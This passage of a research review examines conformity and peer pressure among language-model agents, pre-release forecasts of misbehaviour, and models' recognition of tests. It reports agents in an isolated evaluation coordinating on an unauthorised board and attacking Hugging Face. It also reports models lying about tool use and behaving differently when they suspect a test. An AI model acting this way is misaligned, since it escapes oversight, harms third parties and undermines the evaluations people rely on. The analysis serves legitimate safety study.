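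Most models kept yielding more as the group grew to ten, and some ended up almost always wrong. Only a few of the larger models levelled off at a group of three or four, as people do. In Qwen2.5 32B, the model that Bellina and colleagues examined most closely, conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the participants dissented by giving the correct answer, and it nearly disappeared when the participants split evenly.

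They take this as evidence that models respond to social disagreement and not just to the form of the prompt. But a model that tended to repeat the letter it had seen most often would behave the same way, since an even split leaves no most common letter. A better control would show the model the same letters without any social context, for example as labels left over from another task.

Conformity also rose steadily as the two colours became harder to tell apart, with a rank correlation of 0.97 in Qwen2.5 32B. A model's confidence in the correct answer had no consistent effect once the researchers took difficulty into account. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent that was confident when working alone will keep its answer when other agents disagree.

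Rajasekaran and Vasileiou varied the group's answer instead of the difficulty of the question. They had each model fill in the blank in each of ten sentences many times. GPT-6 Luna, for example, most often called the destruction of the rainforest "relentless". Each model then had to choose between its most frequent word and an alternative, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked the alternative.

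| Extra choices of the group's word, with ten participants | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| A word the model also used when alone | 49 |
| A new word, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 |
| A new word, somewhat close in meaning | 24 |
| A new word, far in meaning | 0 |

When the group's word was one the model also used alone, a single participant raised the model's choice of it by 22 points. On average, the effect grew up to five participants and then changed little. Switching to a word the model also uses alone isn't yielding, because no correct answer is lost. The zero in the last row is encouraging because it suggests that a crowd can't easily make these models accept something that clearly doesn't fit.

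Yang and colleagues' results for a persistent user look similar. Few models gave up easily checked facts, but many gave way on puzzles they could not solve. If agents at work behave like this, a group is more likely to push an agent from one defensible software design to another than to convince it that broken code runs. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou warn that someone could exploit this by moving a model through a series of small, plausible steps. The worry is reasonable, but they tested only single steps, each in a new conversation.

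The small open models in the colour task did accept clearly wrong answers. They are weaker than the models in the word task, and they had to answer with one letter, so they could not reason in writing before answering. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

The word task is also a weak basis for ranking models. With ten participants, Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted by 73 points towards words it already used, and Claude Opus 5.5 by 33. But each figure comes from only eight questions, and the researchers built each model's questions from its own vocabulary, so the two models didn't take the same test.

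### Do models conform in order to fit in?

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested six models for normative influence by comparing their secret and public votes. The prompt places the model in a meeting of 20 people who must vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. It tells the model that it privately prefers one fruit and that several colleagues prefer the other. One sentence then states whether the ballot is secret or public, with names attached.

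With four colleagues, four of the six models followed the others more often when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 didn't, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B hardly reacted to anything. For comparison, five of the six models conformed more when also told that the colleagues had seen the room and noted its lighting and wall colour, which gives a reason to trust their judgement.

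In the colour task, Bellina and colleagues made a similar comparison by telling models either that the other participants would see their answer or that nobody would. They used 100 wordings of each message. Most models conformed more when the answer was public, even though they knew the correct answers to these questions.

These are the closest equivalents of normative influence in language models so far. Simple copying can't explain them, because the colleagues' answers are identical in both conditions. But they don't show that a model wants approval. Training data contains many accounts of people giving in to a group when others are watching, and the sentence about the ballot may prompt the model to continue that kind of story. Similarly, Bose found that naming Asch's experiment made one model far more conformist.

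The fruit vote is also a weak test of yielding, because the model has no preference until the prompt assigns one, and it is sensible to go along with colleagues who care more about fruit. Bito and colleagues ran each prompt 120 times, but they set most of the models to give nearly the same answer every time, so the repetitions provide much less evidence than 120 different decisions would.

An operator may care less about what causes the effect than about how easy the effect is to remove. Agents that work in a shared document or channel see one another's answers by default, so their work usually resembles the public condition. A test with private answers could make them seem more independent than they are at work. The operator could have agents submit their judgements privately and check whether they disagree more often.

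Irrelevant details can also affect which speaker a model follows. Four of the six models sided more with a speaker whose earlier proposals the group had supported. When a different speaker wore a shirt of the same colour, three models followed that speaker more often and one less often. The shirt effect is too inconsistent to support a general rule, but a test in which all the other agents are interchangeable could easily miss it.

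### Who the other agents are

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models on questions from nine sets, including Asch's lines, science and logic. Seven invented participants gave the same wrong answer, and the researchers told each model which participants belonged to its own group. The groups were just called Blue and Green in one version, were AI systems and humans in another, and were different families of models in a third. Some tests also included a participant who gave the correct answer.

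| Model adopted the majority's wrong answer | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| No groups mentioned | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Majority from the model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| … with a correct dissenter from its own group | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| … with a correct dissenter from the other group | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Majority from the other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| … with a correct dissenter from its own group | 5.2% | 3.9% |
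| … with a correct dissenter from the other group | 8.3% | 5.3% |

People, like language models, conform more to their own group than to another, but the effect is much larger in people. In the human study on which Soffer and colleagues based theirs, conformity was 58% with the subject's own group and 8% with another group. One small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, had a baseline of 40.8%, and without it the models' average baseline would be only about 11%.

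A truthful partner helped people resist the majority in Asch's experiment, but dissenters did not help models in the same way. A correct dissenter from the majority's own group made almost no difference, and one from outside could make a model side with its own group more. A company might add a reviewer from a different developer to a team of identical agents, expecting the reviewer's objections to free the others to disagree. If the agents answer without reasoning, these results suggest that the reviewer could instead make them side with one another more.

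Having models reason before answering halved conformity and removed most of the differences between groups. Agents at work often reason before acting, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to their behaviour. Operators sometimes save money by using smaller models without reasoning, and the left-hand column is more relevant to those. Models also conformed less on tasks they could solve more reliably, similar to the pattern in the colour task.

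The two studies' results differ on the influence of other AI systems. Soffer and colleagues found 17.4% conformity to a majority of AI assistants and 11.8% to a majority of humans. But in Bellina and colleagues' experiments, participants labelled as chatbots had less influence than those with no label, while those labelled as scientists or judges had more. One possible reason is that Soffer and colleagues told the model it was an AI assistant like the others, whereas the label "chatbots" may mainly have suggested a poor source. If so, a small difference in how a system introduces its agents to one another could change how much they defer.

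Labels about trustworthiness also affected conformity. Calling the mistaken majority "safety-aligned" raised the rate to 19.6%, and calling it not safety-aligned lowered the rate to 6.2%. Deferring to a reliable source is reasonable, but the models couldn't check the label, and an agent that received such a label from a stranger couldn't either.

Agents that work together for long enough can also judge one another by their track records. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* using KAIROS, a benchmark in which a model takes a quiz with several other players. The model first sees past rounds in which the others always, sometimes or never agreed with its answers. The other players then answer a new question.

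Qwen2.5 14B kept its correct answer 67.5% of the time when other agents that had never agreed with it before chose a plausible wrong one, and 54.0% of the time when those agents had always agreed with it. Earlier agreement also made the model accept corrections more often, 72.5% of the time instead of 67.1%. Song and colleagues call this record "trust", but it measures how often the other agents agreed with the model, not how often they were right, so an agent that shared all the model's mistakes would earn full trust.

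Copies of the same model will probably agree with one another often, so they would build up this kind of record without earning it. However, KAIROS covers only five small open models, and larger ones may not respond as strongly.

Song and colleagues also report that the group made models lose more correct answers than they gained. The quiz makes this result more likely, because each player was equally likely to show any of three behaviours. Two of these put forward a wrong answer when the model had been right on its own, but only one put forward the right answer when the model had been wrong. Real agents that are usually right would offer much better advice, so this test can't show whether adding agents to a real team would lower its accuracy.

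### Letting real agents interact

The invented peers in conformity experiments never change their answers, but agents in a real group influence one another, so a small tendency can grow. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using a game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words. Both agents gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and the game continues until the group settles on one word or time runs out.

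The researchers compared the word an agent tends to choose before it has any memories with the word groups of 24 agents eventually settled on, using four models and eleven word pairs. Sometimes the group exaggerated a preference that single agents already had. In other cases, a group of neutral agents developed a strong preference, or a group settled on the word its members were initially less likely to choose.

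GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but they settled on "African" 59.9% of the time in groups of three, 72.0% in groups of ten, 98.1% in groups of 100 and practically always in groups of 1,000. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so testing one agent or a group of four would have predicted the wrong word for larger groups.

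In a small group, a few lucky early matches can decide the result. In a large group, luck averages out, and the result depends on how the model responds to its memories. If, after a mixed record, the model switches slightly more readily to one word than to the other, that difference compounds over thousands of meetings. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

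Flint and colleagues describe the process in very large groups with one equation:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory *i* will have memory *k* after meeting one with memory *j*. The first term counts agents leaving that state and the sum counts those entering it. The shares stop changing when the agents reach consensus on either word. If only one consensus is stable, a large group will end up there. If both are stable, the outcome depends on where the group starts.

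The method also offers a way to predict a group's behavior from tests of individuals. With two words and five remembered meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers measured the model's choice probabilities for each memory and used them to simulate most of the groups. Simulations of this kind agreed closely with runs in which the models themselves played. An agent's responses to all possible histories predicted the group's behavior far better than its first choice, which was a poor guide.

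Real tasks have far too many possible histories to test them all. The game also rewards agents for matching, so following others is the right strategy rather than a failure. All the agents in a group were copies of one model, and the prompt asked that model to predict what a player would do rather than play the game itself. The specific group sizes therefore don't apply directly to a coding team. But the general point that a result for three agents may not hold for 300 seems likely to carry over.

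Who can talk to whom also matters. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had seven agents judge whether 448 claims checked by the website Snopes were true. In some groups, six agents reported to a central agent, which made the final judgement. In others, each agent exchanged judgements with two to six neighbours for up to ten rounds.

With GPT-4o and a fairly high weight on each agent's own view, groups with two neighbours per agent were right 79% of the time and took 5.1 rounds to agree. With six neighbours, they were right 85% of the time and took 3.4 rounds. But groups with more neighbours per agent also settled more often on a wrong answer with high confidence. An operator who used agreement or confidence as a sign of accuracy could therefore be misled more often by a well-connected group.

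Part of this comes from the researchers' formula, which combined each agent's judgement with its neighbours' after every round. At the setting above, and with everyone equally confident, an agent's own view gets 60% of the weight with two neighbours and 33% with six, so the formula itself makes agents conform more as neighbours are added. When Han and colleagues dropped the formula and let the agents read one another's reports, accuracy still rose, from 71% to 76%, and agreement still came sooner. The direction of the effect therefore probably doesn't depend on the formula, but with standard errors of up to nine points, differences of five or six points are weak evidence.

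### Agreement without influence

When the central agent was a copy of GPT-4o, it agreed with 88% of the judgements from other copies of GPT-4o and 76% of those from Llama 3.3 70B. Han and colleagues conclude that it was more receptive to reasoning that resembled its own. Accuracy can't explain the gap, since the GPT-4o agents were right 75% of the time and the Llama agents 73%. If the central agent's mistakes were unrelated to the other agents' mistakes, it would have agreed with each group about 65% of the time.

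But copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to misjudge the same claims. The central agent might have agreed more with its copies even if it had never read their reports. To test this, the researchers could have it judge every claim before it sees any report. If the 12-point gap is already there, reading the reports didn't cause it.

This is the main difficulty in studying influence between agents. Suppose a company runs ten copies of a coding agent that cannot see one another's work, and each copy must decide each day whether to skip a slow set of tests. On half the days, something in the instructions makes every copy 90% likely to skip them, and on the other days each copy is 10% likely to. Over the year, each copy skips the tests about half the time.

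Someone who knew only that average might treat each decision as a coin toss. All ten copies would then make the same choice on very few days:

2 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.2%

In fact, they would make the same choice on more than a third of days:

0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Copies of an AI agent may agree often enough to suggest strong influence even when they have had no contact. Suppose a company's copies make the same choice on 35% of days, and on 50% of days after the company opens a shared channel. If nothing else has changed, the channel explains 15 percentage points of the agreement, rather than nearly 50.

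The baseline has to come from the same agents in the same situations. Knowing that each copy skips the tests half the time doesn't help, because that average combines the two kinds of day. The company would need to run each copy alone on each day's instructions and record what it does. Asch-style experiments do this by having the model answer every question alone first, which is one of their strengths.

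Soffer and colleagues recommend that systems collect independent judgements before agents see one another's answers. They suggest this to protect against conformity, but it would also give operators the baseline during normal work. It may be the easiest way to measure how deployed agents influence one another.

### Moltbook and the Hugging Face incident

Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 for AI agents to post and comment on, offers a view of agents interacting outside the laboratory, but it is hard to tell from their posts whether they conform to one another. People set up the agents and can tell them what to post, and observers have doubted how much of the activity was the agents' own. A sudden increase in similar posts could come from agents copying one another, from instances of one model reacting alike to the same topic, or from a few owners giving similar instructions.

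To separate these, researchers would need to know which model wrote each post, what its owner had asked for and which other posts it had read. Even then, agents might have read posts on subjects they were already going to write about. An experiment that showed different posts to randomly chosen agents would give much stronger evidence. Without an experiment like this, Moltbook can show what agents write alongside one another but gives little evidence of how much they change one another's behaviour.

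The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved much more serious behaviour, and an independent investigation examined the agents' records. OpenAI was running a security evaluation in which its agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to the August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soffer and colleagues, summarising the published investigations, write that the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and strongly pressured one another to follow the group's norms.

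The record leaves little doubt that agents can communicate and work together at scale without being asked to. It is much less clear how many joined because of the others. The 700 who joined make up about 58% of the agents on the board, but that total could have come about in different ways. If 58% of all the agents on the board would have attempted the same thing alone, the board may have helped them do it without persuading anyone. If only 1% would have, about a dozen agents started something that hundreds of others took up.

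The agents would probably have behaved somewhat alike even without influencing one another. They were taking part in the same evaluation, and METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding how the evaluation was scored, so they had much the same incentive. Their talk of a swarm could partly reflect a shared disposition, since stories about AI collectives are common in training data, although a phrase can also spread from one agent to the next.

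The messages may also have worked in several ways. An agent may have learned a useful fact from another and acted on it. Or it may have decided against joining, then changed its mind because hundreds of others had joined, which would be much closer to Asch's experiment. Conformity tests are relevant only to the second kind of case, and the total of 700 doesn't show how many cases were of each kind.

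The 58% figure is also hard to turn into a rate of conformity, because the roughly 500 agents that didn't join may have read the others' messages and refused, or they may never have seen a call to join. If only 800 agents had seen a call, including all that joined, the rate would be 88%.

Unlike a simple count, records like these can show what an agent was planning before it read a particular message. A change of plan straight afterwards would be fairly good evidence of influence. However, agents that were already interested might read more messages, just as people who push back against Claude may differ from those who don't. The clearest comparison would be to rerun the same evaluation in a sealed simulation and give only some groups access to the board.

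No one had used a conformity test to predict how these agents would behave, so the incident can't confirm or refute such a prediction. The situation also differed from an Asch-style test, in which the experimenter supplies the group and asks for an answer. These agents formed their own group and then acted together. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure agents working separately, but once they were in contact, their results no longer showed what any of them would have done alone. Testing each agent in isolation could not have shown what they would do together either.

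## Do tests built from real conversations predict better than scripted ones?

Few of the deployments described so far came with a forecast to compare with the results. A company that keeps records of real use can make a forecast by having an unreleased model answer messages that users have already sent and counting the bad replies. It can then count again after release to check the forecast.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

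*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes deployment simulation, the version of this method that OpenAI published in June 2026. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, delete the old model's reply and everything after it, and have the new model write the next reply.

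An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. A grading model with fixed instructions counts the known kinds, and the share of replies in each category is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

Deployment simulation replays real conversations, which contain messages with and without pressure in roughly the proportions that occur in actual use. Unlike a pressure test, it therefore estimates the total rate of bad replies directly.

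The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of four GPT-5 models. It tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and false claims about what a tool returned. The researchers measure how far apart a forecast and a real rate are by dividing the larger by the smaller:

error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

For example, if a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, forecasts of 20 and 5 both have an error of 2. A perfect forecast has an error of 1. The measure suits rare events, but it doesn't reflect how many replies the forecast is off by. A forecast of 1 when the true number is 2 has the same error as a forecast of 100 when the true number is 200.

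### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real messages on which earlier models had misbehaved. For nine kinds of disallowed content, they checked whether each method correctly predicted if a new model would misbehave more or less often than its predecessor. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts seven times (54%).

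Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, all on extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction. In the other ten cases, deployment simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times. Having become too easy is a real weakness in a test, but without the ties, the advantage of deployment simulation is fairly small and rests on only ten cases.

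Both methods also use real messages, but deployment simulation takes a random sample, while Challenging Prompts contains only messages that had caused trouble. The comparison is therefore evidence that selecting difficult items makes a test less predictive, even when every item is real. Scripted pressure tests usually select difficult items too, and their messages are artificial. They may well predict worse than Challenging Prompts, but the study didn't include any scripted tests.

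Forecasts of the rates themselves look very good at first. Across 60 combinations of category and model, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the rate by the same amount. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5.

However, much of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2 would have been about as accurate as deployment simulation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the real rates is about 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

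| Cases per 100,000 replies | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | GPT-5.2's real rate | Error of forecast | Error of old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 | 21 | 3.2 |
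| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Mental health | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Deployment simulation did not beat the old rates overall (p = 0.66), although Williams and colleagues had predicted that it would before looking at the results. It came closer than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This pattern is partly automatic, because an old rate is bound to be a good forecast where little has changed. Developers also don't know beforehand which categories will change.

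The 21-fold error concerns "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any difference between the replayed and real rates then had to come from the simulated environment, which accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

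That is encouraging, because a company can improve its simulation more easily than it can predict what users will ask next month. OpenAI says it has since fixed one likely cause, a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. But the 2.5 is a calculated figure, and we won't know whether the fix works until there is another release.

The evidence for better forecasts of rates is weaker than the evidence for better forecasts of direction. OpenAI registered its first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set after the release, but before looking at the real rates. The first set did not significantly beat Challenging Prompts on rates (p = 0.13). The second did (p = 0.006), but the researchers later found an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was, and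 correcting it weakened the result (p = 0.047).

The rate of misbehaviour can also change over time, so a forecast that is right for the first fortnight after release can be wrong a month later. In the typical category, misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between models. OpenAI also changed system prompts during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

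Only OpenAI can replay recent ChatGPT conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested what outsiders could do by repeating the method with about 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. It had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies and compared the resulting rates with those in private traffic.

Forecasts from the public conversations were less accurate but still useful. Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. When two models were compared on one kind of misbehaviour, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A buyer who relied on them for this comparison would still be wrong about a third of the time.

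In six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across eight misalignment categories, which include these six. A few extreme cases probably inflate the larger figure, or the researchers calculated the two differently. Either way, old chats with few tools are a poor basis for predicting how an agent behaves.

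OpenAI tested agents differently, using about 120,000 coding sessions from its own staff. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. The simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past responses from the same tools and read-only network services. A third model then compared a real ending with a simulated one and judged which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without these sources and 49.5% with all of them, where guessing would give 50%.

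The simulation is therefore realistic enough to fool a model, but that doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with the same model gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. Williams and colleagues give predictions for GPT-5.5 but don't compare them with its later use. Simulating a group of agents would be harder, because the other agents would have to respond to whatever the new model wrote.

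### Why real chats and synthetic audits rank models alike

A more direct comparison of real and artificial conversations uses Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models. In a Petri audit, one language model invents a situation, plays the user and writes the tools' responses. Over many turns, it tries to get another model to engage in serious misconduct, such as deception or resisting oversight.

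Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This is surprising, since most of the WildChat sample is short, ordinary chats. About two thirds of the conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are just a greeting.

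Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the tests. Ordinary chats may reveal a general quality that also determines how a model behaves when the stakes are high. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score depends largely on everyday faults, such as making up facts or complying too readily, so both tests measure these faults. In that case, we can learn little from the agreement about rare, serious misconduct. They don't know which explanation is right.

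Release dates may also contribute to the agreement between the two tests. Scores in both followed a similar trend over time, and if newer models do better at nearly everything, even very different tests will rank them in a similar order. Parikh found such a trend for giving in to pressure. Comparing models released within a few months of one another would be a stricter test of the agreement.

The judge was an OpenAI model, so it may have favoured OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the comparison with a different judge and got almost the same ranking, but that judge was an OpenAI model too. They also had to infer some model names in the Petri results from release dates.

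Most importantly, the figure of 0.973 measures agreement between two tests, not how well either would rank models in deployment. Nobody has compared either ranking of the 11 models with their behaviour in use, because companies don't share private conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll could check WildChat against real traffic for OpenAI's own models, and there the average rank correlation within a category was only 0.57. That was a harder task, though, because it involved ranking five similar models on one kind of misbehaviour at a time.

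The result suggests that artificial conversations can be as useful as real ones to someone who wants a rough overall ranking of models to choose between. The result is much less informative about social pressure, because a single misalignment score could easily hide large differences in sycophancy.

### What the forecasts leave out

None of OpenAI's 20 categories covers sycophancy in general or yielding to pushback. The closest are emotional reliance (encouraging a harmful dependence on the chatbot) and mental health (reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs). As the table shows, both forecasts were slightly lower than GPT-5.2's real rates. Both real rates rose, and emotional reliance became about two and a half times as common. Two categories are too few to show that the method is generally worse at predicting how models treat vulnerable users, but they offer no support for relying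 on it for that purpose.

A sycophancy category seems feasible, since OpenAI had already graded sycophancy in live conversations for GPT-5. It might be easier to forecast than the existing categories, because sycophancy is much more common. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. 10,000 replays would contain about 900 examples of sycophancy at the 9% rate Anthropic found in guidance conversations.

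The grader would be a bigger problem than the sample size. OpenAI uses the same grader before and after release, so any flattery it misses would be missing from both the forecast and the measured rate. The forecast could then look accurate even if both numbers were far too low. Experts disagree considerably about what counts as sycophancy, so people would need to check the grader's judgements on real conversations.

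Having a new model regenerate one reply in a real conversation should work best for detecting flattery that occurs without the user pushing back, as most of it did in Anthropic's guidance conversations. The test would show how the model responds to a user's one-sided account of an argument, exactly as the user wrote it.

Replay also covers some pushback, because the sampled conversation may already contain an objection, but that objection was to the old model's behavior. Suppose the old model usually goes along with mistaken users, so they object in only 2% of conversations. The new model corrects them, and they object in 8%. If the new model yields to a quarter of these objections, it will yield in 2% of real conversations. A replay of the old conversations would predict about 0.5%, because only 2% of them contain an objection.

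In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. This may hold for the categories it tracks, since a single reply often shows whether a model will produce hateful content, but it may not hold for pressure, where a user's next message depends on whether the model has just agreed. Simulating further turns would also require a realistic simulated user.

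Random sampling avoids a weakness of Anthropic's stress test, which uses only conversations that had already gone wrong. But OpenAI's sample excludes API customers and ChatGPT Enterprise. Many operators use the models through the API, with their own system prompts. So however well the forecasts predict behaviour in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, they provide almost no evidence of how models respond to improper instructions from operators.

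### Can models tell a test from real use?

Scripted tests may mislead because models can recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. To measure this in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

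| GPT-5.2 transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of covert misconduct | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests that tempt a model to cheat | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

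The copies classed 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each of the study's traditional tests as tests, relying mainly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions. None of these tests measured social pressure, but *SycEval*'s algebra problems and made-up abstracts probably look just as artificial, while a user's casual complaint about some advice might look less artificial.

A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while working. GPT-5.2 could identify almost every AIME transcript as a test, but its reasoning on those problems rarely mentioned oversight or grading. The first column is therefore an upper limit on how much recognition could matter, and a very loose one for ordinary questions.

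The low figures for deployment simulation also come from an easy case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations. A forecast needs a new model to continue a different model's conversations. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the identity of the original model explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation in how test-like a transcript seemed to other models. This share did not decline steadily as the researchers regenerated more of the transcript, and the effect remained even after they had replaced the last nine messages. So replacing one reply probably leaves many traces of the old model.

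The same benchmark gives less extreme results for how well models tell tests from real use. Twelve models judged 746 transcripts from both. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest. Li and colleagues drew their real transcripts from varied public sources, including many coding sessions, which may be harder to tell from tests than ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

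Making a test look realistic doesn't always stop models from recognising it as a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a copy of a coding assistant's working environment to test whether models would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report that models could barely distinguish ordinary tasks in this environment from the institute's real coding sessions. But the models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the tasks were so sensitive.

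An electric-shock experiment will probably have the same problem however well researchers disguise it, because few deployed models are told to shock anyone. Real users often disagree with models about a recipe or a line of code, so a realistic test of pushback should be easier to build.

### Does recognising a test change what models do?

If a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, recognition doesn't affect the result. If every model yields to pressure half as often when it recognises a test, the measured rates will be too low, but the ranking of models may still be correct. The ranking could be wrong if models differ in how well they recognise tests or in how they respond to recognising them.

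Suppose model K yields to 30% of objections from real users but only 10% when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. It will yield to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14% of objections in testing. Model L yields to 20% of objections in every situation, so K looks better in testing even though it yields to real users more often.

The UK institute's case study can't show whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, so they couldn't compare misconduct between models that recognised the scenario and models that didn't. *EvalDetectBench* measures only the ability to recognise a test, and Li and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether models act on that recognition.

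The case study did record something close to social pressure. In some runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 tried to end a task without doing it, and an automatic message asked them to continue. After two or three rounds of these messages, they sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and complied. But Souly and colleagues didn't report whether models that suspected a test gave in more or less often.

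Experiments that change what a model believes are more informative. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, put a note before each prompt telling the model that its behaviour was being evaluated. The bias fell greatly, and almost every model mentioned testing more often in its reasoning. This is fairly direct evidence that knowing about a test can change a model's answer. But the note may also work as an instruction to be careful, and a model that only suspected a test would not receive that instruction.

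*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews other studies that changed a model's internal activity or edited its written reasoning, with mixed results. In one study, strengthening or weakening awareness changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. In another, adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open models. Nobody can therefore correct a test score for evaluation awareness by a standard amount.

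How often a model mentions being tested without prompting is also a poor measure of how often it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite the UK institute's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A company that tracked only unprompted mentions would conclude that its model had become less aware of tests.

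Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve this. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special character to its answer whenever it thought it was being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for predicting the character from the model's internal activity, and none worked reliably. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, made models talk more about being tested by changing their internal activity. But they measured only this talk, which may have little to do with whether a model gives in to a user.

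None of these awareness studies measured sycophancy, conformity or obedience. The closest result is Bose's, which came from naming Asch's experiment in the prompt. Naming the experiment may also hint at the expected answer, so the result can't isolate the effect of recognising a test.

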